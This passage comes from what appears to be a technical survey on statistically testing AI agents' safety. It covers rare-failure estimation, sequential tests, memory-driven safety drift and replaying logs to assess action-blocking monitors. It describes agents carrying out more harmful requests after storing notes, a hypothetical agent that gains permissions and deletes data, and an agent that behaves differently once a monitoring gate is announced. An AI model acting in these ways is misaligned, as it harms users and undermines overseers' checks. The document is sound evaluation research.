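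Rabanser and colleagues found it counterintuitive that agents coped well with technical faults but poorly with new wording. This may be partly because the fault test was mild. In the study's pseudocode, the injector retries a failed call up to three times before returning an error. The retries have success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so all three fail only 10.5% of the time, and the agent would see an error in about 2% of its calls. An agent that makes ten calls per task would see no errors in about four tasks out of five. The researchers caution that their faults and format changes cover only some of the disruptions that agents meet in use.

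Rewording reduced agents' performance more on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's airline tools allow only a few sensible sequences of actions, whereas a slightly different reading of an open question in GAIA can lead an agent to start an entirely different web search. A developer therefore has to test rewordings on the kind of task the agent will do.

A claim about average safety also needs a distribution of conditions, and the study argues that no fixed distribution exists for agents that can encounter arbitrary web pages, tools and instructions. A tester can still state the distribution that the test conditions came from. In this study, it would be the rewordings that GPT-4o writes from a particular prompt, and any bound would apply only to those. Five rewordings are also too few to support a claim about a task. Even if the agent handles all five safely,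 its failure rate on such rewordings could be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately from their overall reliability score, so that an average cannot hide rare but catastrophic harm. They used GPT-4o to check records of the agents' actions for violations, such as changing a booking without permission or refunding the wrong amount. The newest models broke the rules least often. Wrong amounts were the most common violation on the airline tasks.

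Their safety score multiplies the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity, and subtracts the result from 1. Severity is 0.25 for a low-level violation and 1 for the most serious. An agent that commits the most serious kind in 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, as does one that commits only low-level violations in 4% of tasks. A developer with a limit on serious harm needs the number of violations at each level of severity.

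The robustness scores compare accuracy, so they do not show whether rewording or faults made violations more common. A tester would have to count violations in the perturbed episodes to find out. The 26 airline tasks are too few to show that an agent meets a strict limit on violations. Even if an agent completed one reworded version of each task without a violation, the 95% upper bound on its violation rate for similar tasks would be 10.9%.

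## Estimating failures too rare to observe directly

Some failures do so much harm that a developer needs to know whether they happen once in a million episodes or once in a billion. Plain sampling, which runs the agent under ordinary conditions and counts the failures, becomes impractical at such rates. If an agent fails with probability p, the observed rate in n independent episodes has a relative standard error (its standard deviation divided by p) of

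√( (1 − p)/(np) ) ≈ 1/√(np)

Since np is the expected number of failures, estimating the failure rate with an error of 10% takes about 100 failures. A one-in-a-million failure therefore requires about 100 million episodes. A one-in-a-billion failure requires 100 billion, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

Less precise answers take fewer episodes. Three million episodes without a failure support an upper limit of one in a million on the failure rate, but they do not show how far below that limit the rate is. Estimating a failure rate p even to within a factor of ten takes about 3/p episodes, because a test with no failures gives an estimate of zero, and that many episodes are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Importance sampling and multilevel splitting reduce these numbers by spending most of the test on episodes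 that are likely to fail.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling changes the test conditions so that failures become common, then gives each failure a weight that undoes the change. Let P(x) be the probability of condition x in ordinary use and Q(x) its probability in the test. After n test episodes, the estimated failure rate is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ Fᵢ · P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

where Fᵢ is 1 if episode i contains a failure and 0 otherwise. If the tester makes a condition 1,000 times as common, a failure in it counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is *unbiased*, which means that it equals the true rate on average over repeated tests, as long as Q gives some probability to every condition in which the agent can fail.

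Suppose the hazard-zone robot's compass sticks in one episode out of 10,000. The robot fails in 1% of the episodes with a stuck compass and never otherwise, so its failure rate is one in a million. The tester makes the compass stick in half of 20,000 test episodes. About 100 of those 10,000 episodes end in failure, and each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, which is one in a million. Its relative standard error is about 10%. Plain sampling would require 5,000 times as many episodes to achieve the same error.

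This method needs fewer test episodes because it relies on the tester to suspect the compass and to know how often it sticks in ordinary use. If the compass actually sticks ten times as often as the tester assumed, in one episode out of 1,000, the true failure rate is also ten times the estimate, and running more test episodes will not reveal the mistake.

### When the altered conditions miss a kind of failure

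Now suppose the robot has another weakness, unknown to the tester, that makes it fail in two out of every million episodes with a working compass. This brings its true failure rate to about three in a million. The test includes 10,000 episodes with a working compass, so it has only a 2% chance of containing one of these failures. In the other 98% of tests, the estimate is about one in a million, a third of the true rate. If one of the unexpected failures does occur, its weight of nearly 2 raises the estimate to about 100 in a million, more than 30 times the true rate. The estimate is correct on average over all possible tests, but it is much too low in almost every one.

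The usual diagnostic, effective sample size, does not detect this problem. Testers calculate it from the weights w of the observed failures as (Σw)²/Σw², which drops when a few failures carry most of the weight. In a typical test of this robot, all 100 observed failures have the same weight, so the effective sample size is 100, the highest possible value. Yang and colleagues warn that a high effective sample size cannot establish that a test covers every kind of failure, because the calculation leaves out the kinds the test missed.

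An upper bound would give the developer a better idea of the uncertainty. The 10,000 clean episodes with a working compass limit the rate of other failures to 0.03% at 95% confidence, which is 300 times the estimate. Importance sampling can therefore precisely estimate the rate of failures that the tester anticipated while leaving a very loose bound on the rest.

Keeping some ordinary episodes in the test limits the damage. If half of the episodes follow the original distribution, no weight can exceed 2, and the variance is at most about twice that of plain sampling with the same number of episodes. If the tester instead makes the compass stick every time, the test can never reveal the other weakness, and the estimate becomes biased.

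*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar error when estimating how often a small language model would write a toxic story from a given opening. Two existing methods, Twisted SMC and LMTailRisk, steered the model toward toxic stories and corrected for the steering. For one opening, both estimates came within 8% of the reference rate of 4.4 per 100,000. The researchers then lowered the toxicity threshold to include milder stories and reused the stories they already had. The reference rate rose to 28.9 per 100,000, but the two estimates reached only 11.3 and 12.1. Samples concentrated on one definition of failure may therefore give poor estimates of the failure rate under a broader definition.

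### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting leaves the conditions as they are and reaches the failure through intermediate stages. If an episode has to pass levels L₁, L₂ and L₃ in turn, and passing L₃ is the failure, then

P(failure) = P(L₁) × P(L₂ given L₁) × P(L₃ given L₂)

Suppose a failure is an episode in which the robot's total cost reaches 300. The tester runs ordinary episodes and finds that 1% reach a cost of 100. The simulator saves the complete state when each of those episodes reaches 100, and the tester starts new episodes from the saved states with fresh random numbers. If 1% of these reach 200, and 1% of the episodes restarted from the states saved at 200 reach 300, the estimated failure rate is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

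The tester can estimate the probability of a one-in-a-million event without ever observing it in an episode run from the start. If each of k stages has a passing probability a, and the tester runs m independent episodes per stage, the product of the estimated stage probabilities has a squared relative error of about k(1 − a)/(am). The next table gives the number of episodes needed for a 10% relative error.

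| Stages | Probability of passing each stage | Episodes per stage | Total episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 100,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 199,800 | 399,600 |
| 3 | 1% | 29,700 | 89,100 |
| 6 | 10% | 5,400 | 32,400 |

In practice the error is larger, because episodes that restart from the same saved state share a history and are not independent. The tester also has to choose the levels. An adaptive version chooses them during the test, for instance by setting each level at the cost that the top 10% of episodes reached.

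Splitting needs a simulator that can save and restore its state, and enough randomness after each restart for the episodes to differ. It also needs a measure of progress toward the failure. Total cost works well because it builds up gradually, but a motor that breaks without warning has no intermediate stages. If most failures come from episodes that look harmless until late, the early stages will discard nearly all of those episodes, and the estimate will usually be too low. Splitting can therefore miss a kind of failure too, even though it leaves the test conditions unchanged.

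### Learning from weaker agents

Both techniques need information about where failures are likely, which is hard to obtain for an agent that almost never fails. Uesato and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, obtained it from earlier stages of the agent's training, when it failed much more often. They recorded the conditions in which these weaker versions failed and trained a neural network to predict the probability of failure under given conditions.

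To find a failure of the final agent, they ran it in the conditions the predictor rated most dangerous. To estimate its failure rate, they sampled dangerous conditions more often than usual and reweighted the results with the importance-sampling formula. They tested the approach on a simulated driving agent and a simulated humanoid, and compared it with plain sampling.

| Task | Reduction in episodes needed to find a failure | Reduction in episodes needed to estimate the rate within a factor of 3 |
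|---|---|---|
| Driving | 198-fold | 14-fold |
| Humanoid | 3,100-fold | 34-fold |

The reduction in testing was much larger for finding a failure than for estimating the failure probability. One failure is enough for a search, so it can concentrate on the most dangerous conditions, while an estimate has to cover all the failures in the right proportions. If the agent fails in condition x with probability f(x), the estimate varies least when Q(x) is proportional to P(x)·√f(x). If the agent fails 100 times as often in one condition as in another, the first condition's sampling frequency should be raised only ten times as much as the second's. Raising it further would produce failures faster but make the estimate less precise.

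The approach assumes that weaker and stronger agents fail in related ways. But a later agent may have a weakness its predecessors lacked, perhaps because it has learned to drive faster. The predictor would then rate situations that expose this weakness as safe and direct the test away from them.

### Random inputs to a language model

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gave language model research a shared benchmark for rare events. Wu and Hilton fed three small models, with one, two and four layers, random strings of tokens from eight sources, such as fragments of Python code or Spanish words. The task was to estimate how often a chosen target token would be the model's top choice for the next token. Wu and Hilton measured the targets' probabilities, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, by running 4.3 billion random inputs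 per source and model. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 model calls, too few for plain sampling to observe most of the targets.

Two of the methods, ITGIS and MHIS, used importance sampling to favor inputs that seemed likely to produce the target. Another, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), instead used the model's internal activations from just before it chose a token. It split each input's activations into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs as if they were independent, which turned n real inputs into n² artificial combinations.

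Wu and Hilton found importance sampling the most accurate of the methods they compared. Before scoring the methods, they adjusted each one's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, because many of the raw estimates were zero and their scoring rule could not handle zeros. A developer estimating an unknown rate cannot make that adjustment.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the methods without the adjustment, using a scoring rule that accepts estimates of zero. The importance-sampling estimates often collapsed to zero for the rarest targets. QLD avoided zeros but gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest targets. The paper also added a method called GA-AMLS, which applies multilevel splitting to the model's activations. It measures progress by the gap between the target token's score and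 the highest score of any other token.

GA-AMLS was less biased than QLD, but its errors varied more from one target to another. Across the methods, the spread of these errors ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, or factors of about 4 to more than 1,000. An estimate for a single target could therefore be badly wrong even if the method was right on average.

Which method ranked higher depended on the penalty for each kind of error. When Parulekar and Liu penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, GA-AMLS did better than QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and about the same on the two-layer model. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, QLD did better because its estimates were usually too high. A developer who would rather have a false alarm than miss a danger might reasonably choose QLD, but it may not overestimate outside this benchmark.

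The reference values are uncertain too. A one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its measured probability has a relative standard error of about 48%. GA-AMLS also draws activations from a distribution fitted to ordinary ones, and some of the extreme activations it produces may not correspond to any real text. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe its estimates as diagnostic evidence, not safety guarantees.

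### Random answers to a fixed prompt

A language model that samples its words can also fail occasionally on a prompt that it usually handles safely. Because the model assigns a probability to every word it writes, testers can calculate P exactly instead of guessing how often users will send each kind of prompt.

The weighted ensemble method of Liu and colleagues is a form of splitting for text. Suppose a model has written the beginnings of 100 stories, each with a weight of 0.01, and two of them are menacing. The method groups similar beginnings and divides the next 100 continuations equally between the groups. The menacing group, with a total weight of 0.02, gets 50 continuations with a weight of 0.0004 each. The harmless group gets the other 50, with a weight of 0.0196 each. If five continuations in the menacing group and none in the harmless group end up toxic, the estimated probability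 of a toxic story is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%.

Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased no matter how the tester groups the beginnings, though good grouping makes it more precise. A toxicity score is not very informative about the first few words of a story, so their best versions group early text by the model's internal representations and switch to the toxicity score later. They compared the methods on a story about a mysterious cabinet, using 14,336 samples per run and 40 runs with different seeds.

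| Method | Average estimate per 100,000 stories | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Twisted SMC | 1.37 | 4.31 |
| LMTailRisk | 1.67 | 3.72 |
| Weighted ensemble, toxicity score only | 1.86 | 4.79 |
| Weighted ensemble, representations then score | 1.29 | 2.00 |

The reference rate, estimated from about a million ordinary stories, was 1.24 per 100,000. The last method's average differed from it by 4%, compared with 10.5% for Twisted SMC and 34.7% for LMTailRisk. These differences are too small to rank the methods, because the reference rate is based on only 13 toxic stories and has a relative standard error of about 28%, and even the last method's average is uncertain by about a quarter.

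The spread between runs is more informative. Plain sampling with 14,336 stories would have a standard deviation of 2.94 per 100,000, so the best weighted ensemble cut the variance roughly in half. The other three methods in the table varied more than plain sampling would have. The weighted ensemble's clearest advantage was how rarely it gave an estimate of zero: only about 3% of its runs did, while about 84% of plain samples of that size would contain no toxic story. Its standard deviation still exceeds its average, so a developer should not rely on a single run.

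Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger model, on three categories of harmful request. The combined weighted ensemble's estimates differed from the reference rates by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for Twisted SMC and LMTailRisk. The reference rates were between 0.25% and 3.8%, so the results do not establish how well the method works for much rarer failures in a model of that size.

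### Training a copy to fail more often

Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events by importance sampling from a retrained copy of the model. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, trains the copy to produce the rare event more often and penalizes it for diverging too far from the original. The tester then samples answers from the copy and weights each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

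That weight is a product over all the tokens in the answer, so small differences multiply. If the original model gives every token in a 50-token answer a probability 10% higher than the copy does, the weight is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. If the copy learned only one way to produce the event, it could give other ways so little probability that they would rarely appear and would have very large weights when they did.

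To check their estimates, Yang and colleagues mostly used events with no safety meaning, such as whether a particular token appears anywhere in the answer. The reference probabilities for these events can come from the model's next-token probabilities, even if the token never appears. For 50-token answers from GPT-2 Small and events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the method needed about 1,100 answers to get 95% of its estimates within a factor of ten of the reference probability, while plain sampling needed about 92 million. The method reduced total computation by a factor of about 950, including the computation used to train the copy.

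Training a copy saves computation only for rare events. For a sequence of three common words with a probability of 0.26%, the method used about 60 times as much computation as plain sampling. It saved less computation when three words could appear in any order than when the order was fixed, because the copy had to cover more ways of producing the event.

Applying the method to a real danger also requires a training signal that guides the copy toward that danger. Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding a step the failure requires. If the failure is an agent that gains extra permissions and deletes important data, the signal could reward any attempt to issue the delete command. This would waste some samples, because many attempts would fall short of the full failure. Failing to reward one way of deleting the data would be worse, because the copy might almost never use that way. The largest model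 in these experiments had about 2.6 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models.

### Multi-step tasks tested by milestone

When the unsafe event is completing a long, dangerous task, testers can study each stage separately, much as in splitting. A few short attempts at each milestone can then put an upper limit on the much smaller chance of completing the whole task. The Gemini test described earlier, with ten clean attempts at each of four milestones, is an example. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how far that record supports a 1% limit in deployment, at 97.5% confidence.

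The calculation considers every combination of success rates that gives forty failures at least a 2.5% chance. Among these, the chance of passing all four milestones in a row is highest when the four rates are equal. Each rate is then 1 − 0.025^(1/40), or 8.8%, and the chance of passing all four is 0.088⁴, about one in 16,600. By comparison, forty failed attempts at the complete task would only show that its success rate is at most 8.8%.

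If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it must pass all four milestones in a row to complete the task. In a series of B attempts, such a run can start at any of the first B − 3, so the chance of completing the task is at most (B − 3)/16,600. By this formula, the chance stays within the 1% limit for up to 169 attempts. The earlier figure of 185 attempts comes from a more exact, computer-assisted calculation.

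An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes, with any number of failures between them. At a success rate of 8.8%, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven, which gives the limit of ten attempts mentioned earlier.

The difference grows with the length of the deployment. To support a limit of 0.01% over a million attempts, a tester needs about 1,200 clean trials if every failure resets the agent's progress, but about 16 million if the agent keeps that progress. Before using either number, the developer has to find out what survives a failed attempt, such as files, passwords or a running server.

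Both calculations assume, without testing it, that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in deployment than from the prepared test state. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the *transport assumption*. It has to hold whatever has happened before, so it fails if the agent learns from its mistakes or reaches a milestone in a better position than the one the testers prepared. The calculation also assumes that no route skips a milestone.

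A shared cause of success can break the assumption too. Suppose that in 8.8% of deployments the agent thinks of a plan that carries it through all four milestones, and in the rest it fails at every step. Tests that start afresh at each milestone would each measure an 8.8% success rate. Multiplying the four rates would give one in 16,600, but the agent would complete the task in 8.8% of deployments.

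### Finding a failure and estimating its rate

Adversarial testers may report how many failures they found in a given number of attempts. That ratio is not the failure rate in ordinary use, because the testers chose conditions likely to cause failures. In the compass example, the robot failed in 0.5% of test episodes, 5,000 times its assumed rate in use. Importance sampling uses weights to correct for such choices, but this works only if the tester can calculate the weights.

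Wu and Hilton note that any method of searching for failures can become an importance-sampling method if the importance weights are available. A computer program that picks its inputs at random can record the probability of each choice. A human tester who invents a prompt usually cannot say how likely that prompt was in the test or in ordinary use. The prompt proves that the failure is possible and gives the developer something to fix, but the developer cannot calculate a failure rate from it.

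Estimating a rate can also be easier than finding an example. Wu and Hilton describe a model that returns the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code that behaves like a random number. Finding an input that produces a particular code is computationally infeasible, but it is easy to estimate that a random input has a one in 2²⁵⁶ chance of producing it. An unsuccessful search may therefore only mean that examples are hard to find.

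## Stopping early, repeating tests and agents that keep learning

The calculations so far assume that the developer chose the length of the test in advance and ran it once. But a developer who sees a single failure near the end of a test may want to try again, and an agent that keeps learning after release needs a new test whenever it changes. Retesting can be statistically sound in both cases, but only if the developer accounts for every chance the agent gets to pass.

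### Testing until the agent passes

An agent that fails in 1% of episodes passes the 299-episode zero-failure test 5% of the time. If the developer runs the test ten times and accepts the agent if it passes once, the probability of acceptance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Restarting the count after every failure removes the protection altogether, because the agent will eventually complete 299 episodes in a row without failing, after about 1,900 episodes on average. A report of only those 299 episodes would show no failures.

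Extending a failed test also raises the chance of passing an unsafe agent, though by less. For a 1% limit on the failure rate, a test that allows no failures in 299 episodes, one in 473 or two in 628 has a 5% chance of passing an agent that fails 1% of the time. But a developer who starts with the first test and extends it to the next each time the agent fails the test will pass such an agent 9.3% of the time.

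Comparisons between agents have the same problem. Barnard's test is a standard way to compare two success rates after a fixed number of trials. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) simulated pairs of equally good robot policies and applied the test after every trial. The false positive rate rose above the nominal 5%.

### Wald's sequential test

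The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald introduced in 1945, lets the tester pass the agent, reject it or continue after every episode. The tester first names an unacceptable failure rate and an acceptable one, then keeps track of the ratio

Λ = (probability of the results at the unacceptable rate) / (probability at the acceptable rate)

The tester passes the agent when Λ falls to a lower threshold B and rejects it when Λ rises to an upper threshold A. Let α be the accepted risk of rejecting an acceptable agent and β the accepted risk of passing an unacceptable one. *ConSol* (2025) gives the usual thresholds as A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α). These keep the two risks only approximately at α and β, while the slightly stricter A = 1/α and B = β guarantee that the risks do not exceed α and β.

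Suppose a 1% failure rate is unacceptable for the hazard-zone robot and 0.1% is acceptable, with β = 5% and α = 10%. The ratio starts at 1, and the test ends when it falls to 1/20 or rises to 10. Each clean episode multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991, and each failure multiplies it by 10.

- With no failures, the robot passes after 332 episodes.
- With one failure, it usually passes after 587 episodes, and with two, after 842.
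- A failure in the very first episode, or a second failure within the first 256, leads to rejection.

A robot with a 1% failure rate passes this test 4.8% of the time, and the test lasts about 220 episodes on average. A robot with a 0.1% failure rate fails the test about 4% of the time, and the test lasts about 410 episodes on average. A fixed test with similar risks takes 628 episodes for either robot.

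A test that can stop early saves episodes by rejecting bad agents quickly and by letting a good agent recover after an unlucky failure. It still needs at least 299 clean episodes to accept an agent, because an agent that fails 1% of the time would get through any shorter run without a failure more than 5% of the time.

The tester must fix both rates in advance. *Many Steps into One* (2026), which studies agents that reuse stored solutions, calculates the effect of replacing a required rate with an estimate from earlier runs. A nominal 5% risk rose to 34% when the estimate came from 20 runs and 25% when it came from 100, and was still 8% with 1,000 runs.

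### Betting against a high failure rate

A second approach treats the test as a series of bets. The tester starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the agent fails in at least 1% of episodes. After each episode, the tester's wealth is multiplied by

1 + κ(0.01 − F)

where F is 1 if the episode failed and 0 if it did not. The tester chooses κ, the size of the bet, before seeing the result. If the true failure rate is 1% or more, no choice of κ makes the wealth grow on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it *ever* reaches $20 to 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check after every episode and declare the limit met as soon as the wealth reaches $20. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses this formula with κ no larger than 0.5, but larger bets are valid as long as the wealth cannot become negative.

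| κ | Effect of a clean episode | Effect of a failure | Clean episodes needed if none fails | Extra clean episodes per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.010 | +1.01% | Lose everything | 299 | Cannot recover |
| 0.909 | +0.91% | Lose 90% | 332 | 254 |
| 0.5 | +0.50% | Lose 49.5% | 601 | 137 |

The first row is the zero-failure test. In the second, the wealth always equals 1/Λ, so the test is Wald's test from the example without its rejection rule. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) prove in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* that Wald's test is in general a betting test with the best bet for a known alternative. Smaller bets suit agents that fail more often. If a robot fails in 0.5% of episodes, or one in 200, the tester's wealth at κ = 0.909 will usually shrink over a long test, because recovering from each failure takes 254 clean episodes. At κ = 0.5, the wealth will typically reach $20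 after roughly 1,900 episodes.

A *confidence sequence* makes such bets against every possible failure rate at once. It gives a bound after each episode, and with 95% probability all of those bounds are correct. In one simple version, the tester averages the probability of the results over all failure rates from 0 to 100%. The tester then rules out a rate u once that average is 20 times the probability of the results at u. After n clean episodes, this happens when

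1 / [ (n + 1)(1 − u)ⁿ ] ≥ 20

The betting test needs 984 episodes without a failure to rule out a 1% failure rate, more than three times as many as the fixed test. Much of the increase comes from spreading the bets over failure rates such as 50%, so a tester who expects rare failures should concentrate the bets on low rates.

### How many trials early stopping has saved

Most of the measured reductions in testing come from comparisons of robot policies. The STEP method, by Snyder and colleagues, sets a maximum number of trials in advance and spreads the risk of error evenly over them. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) introduced N-SCORE, a betting test that multiplies the wealth by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀) after each pair of trials, where r₀ and r₁ are the two policies' scores and ξ is the size of the bet. N-SCORE can use partial credit, such as the share of subtasks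 completed, as well as success or failure. Both teams applied their methods to recorded trials to see when testing could have stopped.

| Comparison | Method | Trials in the fixed plan | Trials with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages of training at folding a towel | STEP | 100 | 38 to 46 |
| Two policies on five robot tasks, success or failure | STEP | 500 | 376 |
| Same tasks, partial credit | N-SCORE | 500 | 286 |
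| Two policies on five simulated tasks, partial credit | N-SCORE | 2,000 | 598 |
| PPO and DDPG policies on seven control tasks | N-SCORE | 14,000 | 894 |

These percentages depend on how many trials the fixed plan allowed. In the last row, each policy had 1,000 trials per task, but six of the seven comparisons needed fewer than 80. The savings also depend on how much the policies differ. When two policies placed a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of trials, neither STEP nor the other sequential methods reached a decision within 100 trials of each.

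*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) ranks several policies with up to 50% fewer hardware trials than other methods with statistical guarantees. Once it settles a comparison, it passes that comparison's share of the allowed error to the undecided ones. For language-model agents, Bhardwaj (2026) calculates in *AgentAssay* that detecting a 10-percentage-point drop in success rate takes about 100 trials per scenario when the number of trials is fixed in advance. Wald's test cut the number of trials by 78% across three scenarios, including customer support and code generation. These results concern ordinary task success. The savings are smaller for rare failures, about a third for the safe robot in the example.

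Sequential tests also require the test items to be in random order and the agent to stay the same throughout. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) warns that a model that drifts during the evaluation can invalidate the decision to stop.

### Safety drift in agents that learn during use

Some agents change with every task because they store notes on what worked and consult them later. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such notes affect safety even if they contain nothing harmful. Agents built on seven language models first collected notes from harmless web or household tasks. The team then gave them harmful requests, each with the three most relevant notes. The models' weights never changed. For four of the models, the table gives the share of harmful requests that the agents carried out.

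| Model | Web requests, before | Web requests, after | Household requests, before | Household requests, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 50% | 21.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 23% | 30.1% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 61% | 24.5% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 77% | 15.6% | 21.2% |

Individually, some of these increases are small enough to be due to chance, but the share rose in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark. The notes described how to complete tasks but never when to refuse them. In a version of the experiment where memory kept growing during use, GPT-4o's rate on the web requests rose from 37% to 51%. It rose only to 38% when the team replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length, so longer prompts were not the cause. Notes about refusing harmful tasks reduced the damage, but they also made agents refuse harmless ones.

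*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect in a coding agent, which refused 99.4% of harmful programming requests at first but only 54.4% after three rounds of storing strategies from ordinary software repairs. Shao, Ren and colleagues also let two small models train themselves for 200 steps and tested them every ten. The models' safety declined gradually, whereas most of the decline in Zhao and colleagues' memory experiments came early. A developer therefore has reason to test soon after learning starts and to keep testing afterward.

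These experiments show that safety can decline without an attacker, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) treats the frequency as an open question and recommends measuring it with a fixed set of safety tests.

If an agent updates its memory after every episode, 299 test episodes come from 299 slightly different agents. The developer can avoid this by freezing a copy of the agent and its memory, then testing and releasing that copy. A separate copy can keep learning until the next test.

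### When old evidence still counts

If the old version of an agent passed a test without failures, that result is direct evidence about the new version only in episodes where both would have acted the same way. The new version's failure rate therefore cannot exceed the rate of episodes in which the old version failed or the two versions differ. If a developer checks 1,000 recorded episodes and finds that the versions differ in 20 and the old version failed in none of the other 980, the 95% upper bound on the new version's failure rate is about 2.9%. Rerunning the 20 episodes with the new version could lower that bound.

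In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) turned this reasoning into a method for assessing a change before it takes effect. Their main example is a *gate*, which blocks an agent's action if a monitoring model rates it too risky. The method replays each recorded episode under the new rules and sorts it into one of three cases.

1. The new rules would never have intervened, so the recorded outcome stands.
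2. The new rules would have ended the episode. The developer declares in advance how to count a stop, and any harm before it still counts.
3. The new rules would have blocked an action and let the agent try something else. The log contains no outcome for this, so the developer reruns the episode from a saved state or assumes the best and worst possible results.

The team recorded 7,200 episodes of an agent running commands in an isolated computer environment, then assessed two gates of the third kind. The team would approve a gate only if the harm rate was at most 25% and the agent still succeeded often enough.

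| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harm rate with blocked episodes rerun | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate in a live test | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision | Decline | Approve |

The log alone was not enough to make either decision, but the reruns led to the same decisions as the live test. With the log already available, the reruns took half as many calls to the agent as a live test large enough to make both decisions reliably.

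The method depends on assumptions that we cannot confirm from the log. It assumes that nothing else changes, including the model, the tools and the users. It also assumes that the agent does not anticipate the gate. When the team announced the gate in the agent's instructions, the agent gave up on tasks more often than the replay had predicted. Finally, the method assumes that reruns behave like live episodes from the same point. For gate 2, if the outcome probabilities in a rerun could differ from those in a live episode by more than about 26 percentage points, no number of reruns could reliably establish that the gate meets the 25% limit.

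The log must also include details such as the step at which harm occurred. For a gate that ends episodes, leaving this detail out raised the highest harm rate consistent with the evidence from 6.4% to 15.9%.

*AGENT-RISK* is therefore best suited to small changes around a fixed model. When the team replaced the model, the new one reproduced none of the 99 recorded episodes, so the old log was no use for testing it. The experiments used one family of open models, with harm rates far above 1%.

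### One error budget for many versions

If a developer tests every version at 95% confidence, the chance of ever releasing one that fails too often grows with each test, as it does when one agent is tested repeatedly. To limit that chance to 5%, the developer can divide the 5% among all future tests. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026), which concerns robot policies trained in simulation, gives a schedule for an unlimited number of tests. The first test gets 1/2 of the total, the second 1/6, the third 1/12 and test number j gets 1/(j(j + 1)), so the risks add up to 5%.

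| Version | Share of the 5% risk | Clean episodes for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 368 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 477 |
| 3 | 0.42% | 546 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 766 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 1,216 |

Even the hundredth version needs only about four times as many episodes without a failure as a single test would. But a version with a 0.1% failure rate would fail the 766-episode test more than half the time, so later tests should allow some failures and run even longer. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends reporting both the chance of accepting a good update and the chance of accepting a bad one.

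Tests do not always need to share an error budget. If each version replaces the last and the developer only needs to limit the risk that a given unsafe version passes, a 5% limit on each test is enough. A developer may also accept a few mistakes among many correct approvals. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) allows more risk per test as the number of accepted updates grows.

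Reusing the same test items is also a problem because each decision gives some information about them. After several rejections, the next version may do better on those items without being better in general. The method in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) gives the process that proposes updates only a pass or fail result for each one. It then divides the error budget across all the comparisons that any sequence of decisions could lead to.

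Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, tested a budget of this kind on a language model that repeatedly rewrote its own instructions. In each of 48 rounds, the model proposed eight new versions. A version qualified only if it gained at least 2 percentage points on mathematics and lost no more than 2 on general knowledge. The team's sequential method, BranchCert, reached the correct decision in every replay after reading 19.4% of the scores on average. A common shortcut accepts the first version that beats the current one on three mathematics problems without scoring lower on a small general-knowledge sample. It accepted an unqualified version in 57.8% of replays, and in 78.6% with samples of ten problems. Neither requirement concerned safety, but a developer could replace the general-knowledge test with a safety test.

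### Watching for a rise in the failure rate

A released agent can also become less safe between tests, for instance because its users or tools change. A *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) chart detects this by updating a score after every episode. With the rates from Wald's test, a failure multiplies the score by 10 and a clean episode by 0.991, but the score never falls below 1. Without that floor, a long clean record could hide a recent change. The owner investigates when the score reaches a chosen threshold.

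| Alarm threshold | Average episodes to detect a rise from 0.1% to 1% | Average episodes between false alarms at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 340 | 38,000 |
| 1,000 | 490 | 330,000 |

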